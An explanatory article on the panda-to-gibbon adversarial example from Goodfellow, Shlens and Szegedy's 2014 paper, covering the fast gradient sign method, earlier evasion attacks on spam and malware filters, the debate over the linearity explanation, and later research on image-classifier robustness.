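# The panda-to-gibbon image and how it came to stand for the fragility of neural networks

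## What the picture shows and what came before it

The panda-to-gibbon image is a row of three pictures from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a paper that the Google researchers Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in December 2014. It has become the standard illustration of an adversarial example, an input deliberately designed to make a machine-learning model err. The paper used it to demonstrate a fast way of producing such inputs. The altered panda picture fooled GoogLeNet, the image classifier that had won that year's competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The competition's 1,000 classes include both the giant panda and the gibbon.

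The left panel is a photograph of a panda. The text below it shows that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. A plus sign and the factor .007 separate it from the middle panel, a square of coloured static labelled "nematode" (a kind of worm) with 8.2% confidence. The right panel, after an equals sign, looks like the same photograph again, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

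The row shows that the original photograph plus a tiny multiple of the static equals the new photograph. The static is the perturbation, the pattern of changes that the researchers added to the pixel values, and the middle panel shows it before it is multiplied by .007. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the figure with a warning that the amplification is "for visualization purposes only". The panel would look blank if it showed the static at its true strength. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the figure without that warning, and its caption describes the middle image as "a very small amount of carefully constructed noise", even though the static in the panel is clearly visible.

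Many people are puzzled that GoogLeNet labels the static a worm. The network has to divide 100% among its 1,000 classes whatever picture it receives, so some class will usually score highest even for static. The worm's 8.2% is low but not negligible, since an even split would give each class 0.1%. The static doesn't contain a faint image of an ape, and GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon" only in combination with the photograph.

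### From pixels to percentages

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Ordinary image files use 8 bits for each number, which allows 256 values, from 0 to 255. Software rescales these numbers before passing them to GoogLeNet, which takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the network receives the panda as a list of 150,528 numbers. The perturbation is another list of the same length, and adding it to the photograph means adding the two lists entry by entry.

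The network works through the list in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters that training has fixed, adds up the products, applies some simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero, and hands the results on. The last layer produces one score per class, which may be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ into shares of a whole:

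$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the shares add up to 1. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the first score from 2 to 6 increases its share to 99%.

Softmax percentages depend only on the differences between the classes' scores, so they allow a rough reconstruction of what happened inside GoogLeNet. In the original photograph, the other 999 classes shared 42.3%, so the panda's score led the gibbon's by at least 0.3. In the altered one, everything except "gibbon" shared 0.7%, so the gibbon's score led the panda's by at least 5. The perturbation therefore moved the gap between the two scores by more than 5 points. Because softmax turns a moderate lead into a percentage close to 100, this looks like a swing from mild confidence in the right answer to near-certainty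 in a wrong one. The percentage describes how far apart the scores are and is not by itself a measured chance of being right.

Altering the photograph effectively requires knowing whether to raise or lower each pixel value. The gradient, a tool from training, gives this direction. Training uses a measure of error that grows as the share for the correct label shrinks. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from that error through the layers to find how the error would change if each parameter moved a little, and training then moves the parameters to reduce it. With the parameters held fixed, the same procedure can find how the error would change if each pixel value moved a little. The result is the gradient with respect to the pixels, a list of 150,528 numbers that are positive where a higher pixel value would raise the error and negative where a lower one would. The static in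 the middle panel consists of the plus and minus signs of these numbers.

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label rather than a chosen one. The panda attack was both, since it used GoogLeNet's parameters to calculate the gradient and pushed the photograph away from "panda" without aiming for "gibbon" or any other label. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, illustrates the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks with an intruder at a door guarded by face recognition. The intruder needs the system to mistake them for someone with access, not just for anyone else.

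### Attacks before the panda

Many papers date the study of such attacks from 2014. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call this date the field's primary misconception and put the start ten years earlier, with work on junk mail. Biggio has a stake in this claim because he did some of the earlier work, but the older papers support it.

A typical spam filter of the early 2000s gave each word a weight according to how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate mail, added up the weights in a message and blocked the message if the total passed a threshold. Words typical of legitimate mail lowered the total, so spammers could try to get a message through by adding such words, but they had to work out which ones to use. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls two attempts that he presented at a spam conference at MIT in 2004.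 In the first, he added random words, and only 0.04% of the messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 messages with random words to a single user, used a hidden remote image to learn which had arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. This filter identified a small set of words that helped messages get through. He judged the method impractical because a mail program that blocks remote images defeats it.

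Later the same year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled the contest mathematically as a game between a filter and an adversary who knows everything about the filter (a white-box attacker, in today's terms). They assigned a penalty to each change to a message and showed how to compute the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that would get the message through. Image researchers would pose a similar problem nine years later, with pixels in place of words.

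*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2005 paper by Lowd and Meek, measured how many words a spammer had to add to a message to get it past a filter. Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on half a million messages from Hotmail users. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better, and adding 150 or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. If the attacker could send test messages to the filter, 30 were enough.

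These filters were linear, so they only added up weights, and some researchers hoped that more complicated models would resist attacks. Biggio and Roli recount that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and found that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the samples. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the model's nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and Roli thought instead that the attack was suited to linear models and that nobody had yet designed one for nonlinear models. Researchers then used the model's gradient to design such an attack.

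*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published in 2013 by Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues and posted online again in 2017, describes an attack on support vector machines (a widely used type of classifier) and neural networks. The attack changes a malicious file step by step, in whichever direction most quickly lowers the detector's score for "malicious", while keeping the file within a set distance of the original. The group demonstrated it on handwritten digits and then on PDF malware, where an attacker can add content but cannot safely remove any. They also tried it without access to the detector, by training a substitute on similar data and attacking that.

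They limited how much they could change a file, then looked for the change within that limit that made the detector most confidently wrong. The smallest change that worked would only barely get the file past the detector, and would fail as soon as the defender adjusted the threshold. The panda image was made with the same approach, using a fixed limit on the change to each pixel value and aiming for the largest error that one quick step could produce.

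*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, gave adversarial examples their name. It was posted in December 2013, a year before the panda image, and Goodfellow, then at the University of Montreal, was one of its seven authors. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to see which features a network relies on. They were not thinking about attackers. They searched for the smallest change that would alter a label and expected to see the background or the shape of the object shift, but the changes were almost invisible. Goodfellow says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. He describes his team's discovery and that of Biggio's group as concurrent, and grants that Biggio's group published first.

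Szegedy and colleagues started with an image x and a chosen wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the classifier assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error on the label l, using L-BFGS, an optimisation method that improves its answer over many rounds. The weight also needs tuning, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a second search, wrapped around the first, for the weight that leaves the altered image closest to the original. All this made each example slow to compute, whereas the fast method behind the panda image needs only a single gradient.

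The search was slow, but it succeeded on every image the team tried, in every network. They showed a set of altered photographs that AlexNet, the classifier that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012, labelled as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels.

As with spam, random changes did much less damage than deliberately computed ones. The team added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Computed perturbations about a sixteenth as strong brought its accuracy to zero. The middle panel of the panda figure looks exactly like random noise, but actual random noise of the same strength would very probably have left the image classified as a panda.

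The perturbations also carried over from one model to another. Digits the team altered for one classifier caused error rates from 2% to 87% in others, depending on the pair, and some of the examples fooled networks trained on entirely different images. This finding matters most to an attacker who cannot look inside the target, but the panda figure does not show it because it covers only one photograph and one network. The weakness was not limited to deep networks, since the plain linear classifiers the team tested also failed, as the spam filters had.

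*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) appeared in the same month as the panda and took the opposite approach, using images that contained no recognisable object but still received a confident label. Its main method imitated evolution. A program kept the best-scoring image so far for each class, randomly altered one of them, and used the new version to replace any stored image it outscored. This requires only the network's output percentages, not its gradient. In fewer than 50 generations, the program produced meaningless static that a network for reading handwritten digits labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

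ImageNet was harder, and when the program altered pixels one by one against AlexNet, the median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. When it evolved regular patterns instead, the median rose to 88% after 5,000 generations. Many of these patterns contained a feature of the target class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the digit network to recognise such images as fakes, but evolution still produced new ones that fooled it.

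These pictures suggest a different weakness than the panda does. A network that labels a patch of stitching "baseball" has at least responded to something a person can see, but no one can find anything in the right-hand panda that looks like a gibbon.

The first cases below are the making of the figure and an article in which Goodfellow tried to correct common misreadings of adversarial examples. The later ones cover the picture's use in classrooms and newspapers, a 2018 critique on security grounds, experiments on human and machine vision, and attempts to rerun the attack. The question in each is what the picture made vivid and what it left out.

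## The original figure of December 2014 and how it was made

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses the panda figure to support an argument about why small changes fool neural networks. At the end of 2014, the usual guesses were that the networks were too nonlinear or had fitted their training images too closely. The three Google researchers thought networks were fooled because they behave too much like linear models.

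This explanation led to an easily tested prediction. A linear model's score changes at a constant rate as its input changes, so anyone who knows the rate at one point can calculate the most damaging change directly. If networks are nearly linear, the same shortcut should work on them, without the slow search that Szegedy and colleagues had used a year earlier. The researchers tried the shortcut on a photograph of a panda, and after a single step GoogLeNet classified the altered image as a gibbon.

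The figure shows that the shortcut can work on a large network and a real photograph, but it is a single success and the paper's only ImageNet result. The paper's argument relies mostly on error rates from much smaller pictures.

### From a weighted sum to the panda

A linear classifier computes the score for a class by multiplying each of the n pixel values in an image x by a weight and adding up the products. Mathematicians call this sum the dot product of w and x, written w·x. Adding a perturbation η to the image gives

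$$w\cdot(x+\eta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\eta$$

The photograph's contribution, w·x, stays the same, so an attacker who wants to raise the score only has to make w·η as large as possible.

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. Every pixel value contributes its own product to w·η, so the attacker can choose the best change for each one without considering the others. Where the weight is positive, the best choice is to add ε, and where it is negative, to subtract ε. Each product then equals ε times the size of the weight, and no negative products remain to cancel the positive ones. If the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by

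$$w\cdot\eta=\varepsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots+|w_n|)=\varepsilon m n$$

This total grows with the number of pixel values, n, but ε does not. An attacker can therefore have a bigger effect on a bigger image with the same barely visible change to each pixel value. The researchers called this "accidental steganography", after the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking pictures. A linear model responds to whatever lines up best with its weights, even if the picture also contains something far more prominent, such as a panda.

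"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also argues that a good classifier should ignore such changes, because a difference too small for an ordinary image file to store should not affect the label.

A neural network has no single list of weights that connects pixels to scores. Over a short enough distance, however, its error changes almost in a straight line, so the gradient can take the place of w. If J(θ, x, y) is the error of a network with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y, then

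$$J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx J(\theta,x,y)+\eta\cdot\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)$$

where the last factor is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The same reasoning as before gives the change that raises the error most:

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The researchers made the panda picture with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They ran the photograph through GoogLeNet, used backpropagation to find the gradient of the error, kept only the plus and minus signs, multiplied those signs by 0.007 and added the result to the photograph.

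FGSM keeps only the signs, so a pixel value that barely affects the error changes as much as one that affects it strongly. This gives the middle panel of the figure its harsh, even look. Each of a pixel's three colour values goes either up or down, so the static has essentially eight colours.

The method works only if the network's response is fairly straight over a distance of ε, which the researchers had reason to expect. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so their response consists of two straight pieces. Maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, also respond in straight pieces. Engineers favour such units because they make networks easier to train. Sigmoid units respond along an S-shaped curve, but engineers tune networks that use them so that the units operate mostly in the nearly straight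 middle of the curve. The researchers concluded that the models that are easiest to train are also easy to fool.

### Why random noise does not do the same

A worked example shows how much it matters that the signs in the static come from the gradient and not from chance. GoogLeNet takes in 150,528 pixel values, and ε in the figure is 0.007. If the average size of the gradient is 0.01, changing a typical pixel value by 1 would shift the score by 0.01, and changing it by 0.007 would shift the score by only 0.00007.

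If all 150,528 changes push the score in the same direction, they shift it by about 10.5 points. If the sign of each change is random, about half push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The typical imbalance is the square root of 150,528, or about 388 changes, which shifts the score by about 0.03 points. The aligned pattern shifts the score about 388 times as far, although both patterns change each pixel value by the same amount and look like static.

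A shift of 0.03 would move the panda's original 57.7% by less than one percentage point, while 10.5 would be more than enough to overturn the classification. The paper gives no gradient for GoogLeNet, so the gradient of 0.01 is an assumption, but it is compatible with the percentages in the figure. Those percentages imply that the gap between the panda and gibbon scores moved by at least 5.3. If GoogLeNet were exactly linear, the gap would need an average gradient of at least 0.005 to move that far.

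Szegedy and colleagues had already found that random noise makes a poor attack. The 2014 paper also tests it as a defence. The researchers trained one maxout network on handwritten digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on digits with each pixel changed by a random amount of up to ε. Under an FGSM attack, the first network misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits with an average confidence of 97.3%, and the second misclassified 90.4% with an average confidence of 97.8%. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4%, so the noise gave almost no protection. On average, random noise has a dot product of zero with any gradient, and in many cases it makes the image easier to classify. Training with a great deal of noise can therefore still leave out the specific pattern that causes the errors.

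### Error rates the figure leaves out

The paper's main measurements come from two standard collections of small images. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers attacked whole test sets with FGSM and recorded how often the classifier was wrong and how confident it was.

| Classifier and images | ε | Misclassified | Average confidence when wrong |
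|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear), MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

These numbers are better evidence than the panda that FGSM works reliably, because they cover thousands of images. But the panda figure shows an invisible change to one photograph, while the MNIST error rates come from changes that are easy to see. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels. In a footnote, the researchers gave a reasonable defence of testing digit classifiers this way. They argued that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate any change smaller than 0.5, and that people can read the altered digits easily.

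The most informative row in the table is the one for the RBF (radial basis function) network. Each of its units responds most strongly at a stored point, and the response fades with distance in every direction. FGSM still made the network misclassify more than half of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. A linear score, by contrast, keeps rising as long as the input moves in the right direction, even far from any training image. On this account, the 99.3% confidence in the panda figure is a more striking effect of linearity than the wrong label.

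RBF networks are not a ready replacement, however, because they generalise poorly. An object that shifts or changes shape soon moves out of range of the stored points. The researchers tried deeper versions and related designs, but every model that resisted the attack also made many errors on its training set.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports a similar comparison on inputs with no object in them. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved their meaningless pictures step by step, but this test fed 10,000 samples of random noise to classifiers trained on MNIST. The maxout network gave some digit more than 50% confidence in 98.35% of cases. A linear softmax model did so in 59.8%, and the RBF network never did. Random noise succeeds here because there is no photograph to preserve, so the attacker can make the noise as strong as they like.

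Two other remedies failed. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks, each with a different random start, still left an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group. The team also tested a model trained to represent what digits look like as well as to tell them apart, on the idea that it could distinguish altered digits from real ones. Its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary digits and 97.5% on adversarial ones.

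### Why different networks make the same mistake

Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial examples made for one model often fool others. They had also suggested that such examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered throughout the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals. But this would make the first finding hard to explain, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to have their pockets in the same places.

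The linear explanation accounts for this more easily. If models trained on the same task learn roughly the same weights, a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights will also line up with another's. The direction of the change then matters much more than the exact image it produces, and adversarial examples should fill broad regions. The researchers tested this by varying ε, the size of the change in the FGSM direction, for a single digit. Once ε was large enough, the maxout network misclassified the digit over a wide range of values. When they added perturbations computed for some digits to other digits, the network misclassified 47.2% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 93.0%.

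The researchers also tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They made adversarial digits with a maxout network and ran them through a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The linear explanation predicts this difference, since the softmax classifier is linear and the RBF network is the least linear of the three.

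But 54.3% is also high, since guessing among the nine wrong digits would produce agreement about 11% of the time. The researchers inferred that the RBF network is partly linear too. A more mundane explanation is that some digits resemble each other, so almost any classifier is likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. The researchers granted that their hypothesis did not account for every shared mistake.

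### Training on the attack

The "harnessing" in the paper's title refers to adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues had tried training networks on adversarial examples, but their search was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM needs only one extra gradient, so the 2014 team could make fresh examples throughout training, always aimed at the current version of the network. They trained it to minimise the average of two errors, one on the ordinary image and one on its adversarial version:

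$$\tilde J=\tfrac12 J(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12 J\big(\theta,\;x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big)$$

Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on those it still misclassified was 81.4%. Adversarial examples also continued to transfer between the two networks. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of those made with the original, and the original misclassified 40.9% of those made with the adversarially trained network.

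The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the 17.9% error rate does not show how the network would perform against a stronger attack. Later researchers worked on that problem using multi-step methods.

Adversarial training also lowered the error rate on the normal test set of digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, one of the main benefits the paper claimed for it. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and its error rose to 1.14%. With it, the error averaged 0.782% over five runs, about equal to the best result then known for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged.

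"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also explains why adversarial training works better on deep networks than on linear models. To resist the attack, a classifier has to give the same output throughout a small region around each training image and still give different outputs for different images. A linear model cannot do this, since its output changes at the same rate everywhere. A network with a large enough hidden layer can approximate any function, including one with flat regions in the right places, although ordinary training does not favor such a function. The paper therefore calls it "somewhat misguided" to treat adversarial examples as a flaw specific to deep networks.

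### The linear explanation after 2014

The paper's linear models classified digits under visible changes, while its invisible change was to a photograph and fooled a deep network. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, tried to fill this gap with a linear model trained on ImageNet, which he described in the blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* on 30 March 2015 (Karpathy, 2015). He shrank 1.2 million photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a classifier with no hidden layers, only one weight per pixel value for each class. The gradient of a class score in such a model is the list of weights for that class, so to push a picture towards "goldfish", he added a small multiple of the goldfish weights.

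A version of the model with weak regularisation (a penalty in training that keeps weights small) gave 100% confidence to wrong labels on pictures that looked virtually the same as the originals. Stronger regularisation made the weights smoother and the model harder to fool, but less accurate. The best version labelled only 3.0% of photographs correctly, which is far better than guessing among 1,000 classes but makes it a weak stand-in for GoogLeNet. The experiment still shows that invisible attacks on photographs don't require a deep network.

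*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* also contains a version of the argument small enough to check by hand. A linear model with ten inputs and weights of 1 or −1 gives one example a score of −3, which corresponds to a probability of 5%. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 5 and the probability to 88%. A change of 0.5 is easy to notice when the inputs are between 1 and 5 in size, but with tens of thousands of inputs, each change could be tiny and still raise the score by 5.

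Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed this last step. A bigger image increases both the effect of the perturbation, w·η, and the original score, w·x. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant. Shifting the score by 10 points matters little if the original image is 1,000 points from the boundary.

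They tested this on the digits 3 and 7 by enlarging the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of pixels by about 50. They then trained a linear classifier at each size and measured the perturbation needed to make it misclassify 99% of the test digits. Spread evenly over the image, this came to about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so enlarging the images did not make the classifier easier to fool.

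The result rules out the simplest reading of εmn, that more pixels always mean more vulnerability. It is weaker evidence about photographs because the researchers made the extra pixels by interpolating between the old ones, which stretches the digit and its weights together. The original score also grows in proportion to n only if the weights match the image consistently. If positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, the score grows more slowly than the change caused by the perturbation.

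*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves a result that falls between the two positions. In many standard designs, the summed size of an untrained network's gradient (m times n in the formula above) grows as the square root of the number of inputs. For a given ε, going from the 784 values of an MNIST digit to GoogLeNet's 150,528 would then multiply the effect by about 14. The 2014 argument implies a factor of 192, and Tanay and Griffin's implies no relative gain.

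Tanay and Griffin also constructed a case in which a linear model has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to use only the right half. Moving a black-half image across the boundary meant lightening that half, so the image came to resemble the other class. Linearity and 10,000 pixels were therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, contrary to the claim in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient.

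They also compared the perturbations. Those that fool a linear model on 3s and 7s are plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the panda's is fine-grained static that doesn't resemble anything. They doubted that the two cases were the same phenomenon. That seems reasonable, but Karpathy fooled linear models with nearly invisible changes to photographs, which is evidence against explaining the difference by whether the model is linear or deep.

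Their alternative starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate two classes of real images well and still tilt so that it passes very close to them, along directions in which the images hardly vary. Training does little to correct this tilt because it affects almost no real images. In one calculation, they assumed that the variance of the data was a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed the labels of only 0.2% of the images. Stronger regularisation limits the tilt, which fits Karpathy's observation that it made his classifier harder to fool.

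*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) makes part of the 2014 argument exact. It introduces the problem with a picture of a panda and proves a theorem about convolutional networks, the family to which GoogLeNet belongs. The theorem covers networks with random weights that sort inputs into two classes. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, there is at least a 95% probability that a single gradient step of bounded length reaches an input that the network puts in the other class. The bound depends on the network's design but not on n, the number of values in the input. If most of those values are well away from zero, the step is smaller than the input by a factor of about √n, which is essentially the smallest change that could work.

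The proof has three parts. First, the network's output probably starts within some constant a of the boundary. Second, the gradient at the input probably has length at least C, another constant. Third, the gradient probably changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, which proves the older claim that the network is nearly linear over the distance that matters. Moving that distance against the gradient therefore lowers the output at a rate of at least 2C/3, for a total of at least 4a/3, which is enough to cross the boundary. This argument is for a continuous path, and a more technical version covers the single step.

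The theorem does not cover the panda example, because it assumes random weights and GoogLeNet was trained. It also requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth activation functions. This last condition excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work there. Even so, the panda perturbation is comparable in size to the theorem's. The image has 150,528 values, so the perturbation's length is 0.007 times the square root of 150,528, or about 2.7.

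Measurements on trained networks support the claim about broad regions but complicate the one about linearity. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 images from CIFAR-10 and found the shortest route from each to a different label, then the next shortest at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. In a normally trained network, even the changes along the fiftieth direction were hard to see. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, including along random mixtures of these directions, which is strong evidence against isolated pockets.

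Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary curves, and found that adversarial training makes it flatter, so the more resistant network has the more linear boundary. The 2014 paper had described a tension between linear models, which are easy to train, and nonlinear ones, which can resist attack. The finding fits poorly with the slogan that networks are "too linear", but it conflicts less with the formula, where the damage depends on m, the steepness of the response, and a response can be linear without being steep.

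Some researchers still rely on the link between FGSM and linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes a way to alter training data so that networks learn little of use from it, by pushing them towards a simple linear rule. To check that the networks had become more linear, the researchers measured how much accuracy the networks lost under FGSM. The researchers took the 2014 explanation for granted, so their measurement cannot count as a test of it.

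Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list local linearity as one of several candidate explanations, alongside a reliance on patterns that predict the label but are easily disturbed. Their own explanation is based on how many images a network will classify as a given thing. They generated images that a standard ImageNet network confidently assigned to a single class and found that these varied in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of one kind of thing vary in about 20. If the images classified as "gibbon" fill so much of the space, some will lie close to any photograph, including one of a panda.

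Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples. They suspect superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, so that small changes to many inputs can interfere with several features at once. In small artificial networks, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed the network's robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. They tested only the second effect in ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, and found it there too.

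## Goodfellow's article on misconceptions: the invisible change and the confidence scores

The panda reached a wider public in July 2015, seven months after the paper, when the data-science website KDnuggets published Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*. The article, which the site lists under 15 July, showed the panda at the top and answered eight myths about such images for general readers. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in San Diego, had argued in *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws* that many of the problems people blamed on deep learning are common to most machine learning. Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio, in whose group he had taken his doctorate, joined the discussion below the post, and the site's editor asked Goodfellow to turn his comments into the article.

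The captions round the two percentages to 60% and 99%, and they call the middle panel a "tiny adversarial perturbation", without the worm label. In a remark that isn't in the paper, Goodfellow also wrote that the attack altered the 32-bit numbers fed to the network, but that the change was too small to affect the 8-bit version of the image used for publication. Taken literally, this means that the left and right pandas in the published figure are identical.

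### How the replies have aged

Goodfellow's reply that deep learning is not especially vulnerable has held up well. His group had produced adversarial examples for every kind of model it had tried, including nearest neighbour, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. Karpathy had made the same correction in March 2015 in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, where he wrote that the fooling results had confused laymen, and that researchers mostly demonstrated them on image networks because "pictures are fun to look at".

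Goodfellow was also right that standard regularisation would not solve the problem. He had tried weight decay and averaging several glimpses of an image, as well as the model averaging and noise described in the paper, all without success. Some purpose-built defences did no better. In defensive distillation, engineers train one network and then train a second to reproduce the first one's percentages instead of the plain labels. Early tests suggested that this cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, then designed stronger attacks, which they report in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* beat the distilled networks every time.

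Researchers still argue about his reply on linearity, but Carlini and Wagner found some evidence for it. They took 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial version. The score for the target class rose almost in proportion to the distance moved, with a correlation above 0.9.

Another myth was that adversarial examples are hard to find and sit in small pockets. Goodfellow replied that networks misclassify most arbitrary points in the space of possible images, and mentioned a network that classified about 70% of random-noise samples as horses. The choice of animal seems arbitrary, since a different network in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* labelled about half of its noise errors "frog" and none "horse". Goodfellow's conclusion is probably right, but noise is odd evidence for it, because errors on noise don't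 show how close the wrong labels lie to a photograph of a panda. The 2014 team also trained a network to make no errors on noise, and a single FGSM step applied to the noise still fooled it. Paiton and colleagues' measurements around real images are more relevant, and they support Goodfellow.

He also wrote that attackers don't need access to the model, because adversarial examples carry over from one model to another. This is true of many attacks, but the panda is a poor example. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reprint the figure and note that this kind of attack has limited ability to fool other models, or even the same model once the image is rotated or rescaled. Attackers do better if they optimise an image against several models at once.

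The reply about human vision has needed the most revision. In 2015 Goodfellow argued that if our brains made the same mistakes, adversarial examples would be optical illusions for us, and they evidently weren't. Three years later he and Elsayed co-authored an experiment in which much larger perturbations did sway people who saw each picture only briefly. Some people thought that the best a classifier could do was to detect adversarial examples and refuse to process them. Goodfellow answered that correct classification must be possible, because people manage it. The experiment weakens this argument too. It is still fair for the panda, which nobody mistakes for an ape, but it doesn't cover every perturbation.

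Goodfellow answered the objection that adversarial examples don't occur in practice by conceding that they very rarely occur naturally, but he gave two reasons to study them. Spammers and other real adversaries exist, and training on adversarial examples can improve accuracy on ordinary examples. He supported the second reason with the result on handwritten digits.

### Are the two published pandas the same picture?

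Goodfellow's remark about the 8-bit image is hard to reconcile with the paper's caption. According to the caption, the .007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. That bit is worth one grey level, so the attack would have moved every colour value up or down by about one level, which an ordinary file can store. Elsayed and colleagues side with the article, writing that the change is smaller than 1/255 of the range of pixel values and so cannot be stored in a standard 8-bit PNG file.

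Goodfellow was an author of all three texts. Which of them is right depends on the scale of GoogLeNet's input pixel values and on how the software turned the altered values back into whole numbers. The table shows the possibilities for a photograph that starts out in whole grey levels.

| Scale of the inputs | One grey level | 0.007 in grey levels | Saved by rounding to the nearest level | Saved by dropping the fraction |
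|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.89 | Every value moves by 1 | Increases vanish, decreases become 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 1.8 | Every value moves by 2 | Increases become 1, decreases become 2 |
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 0.007 | Nothing changes | Increases vanish, decreases become 1 |

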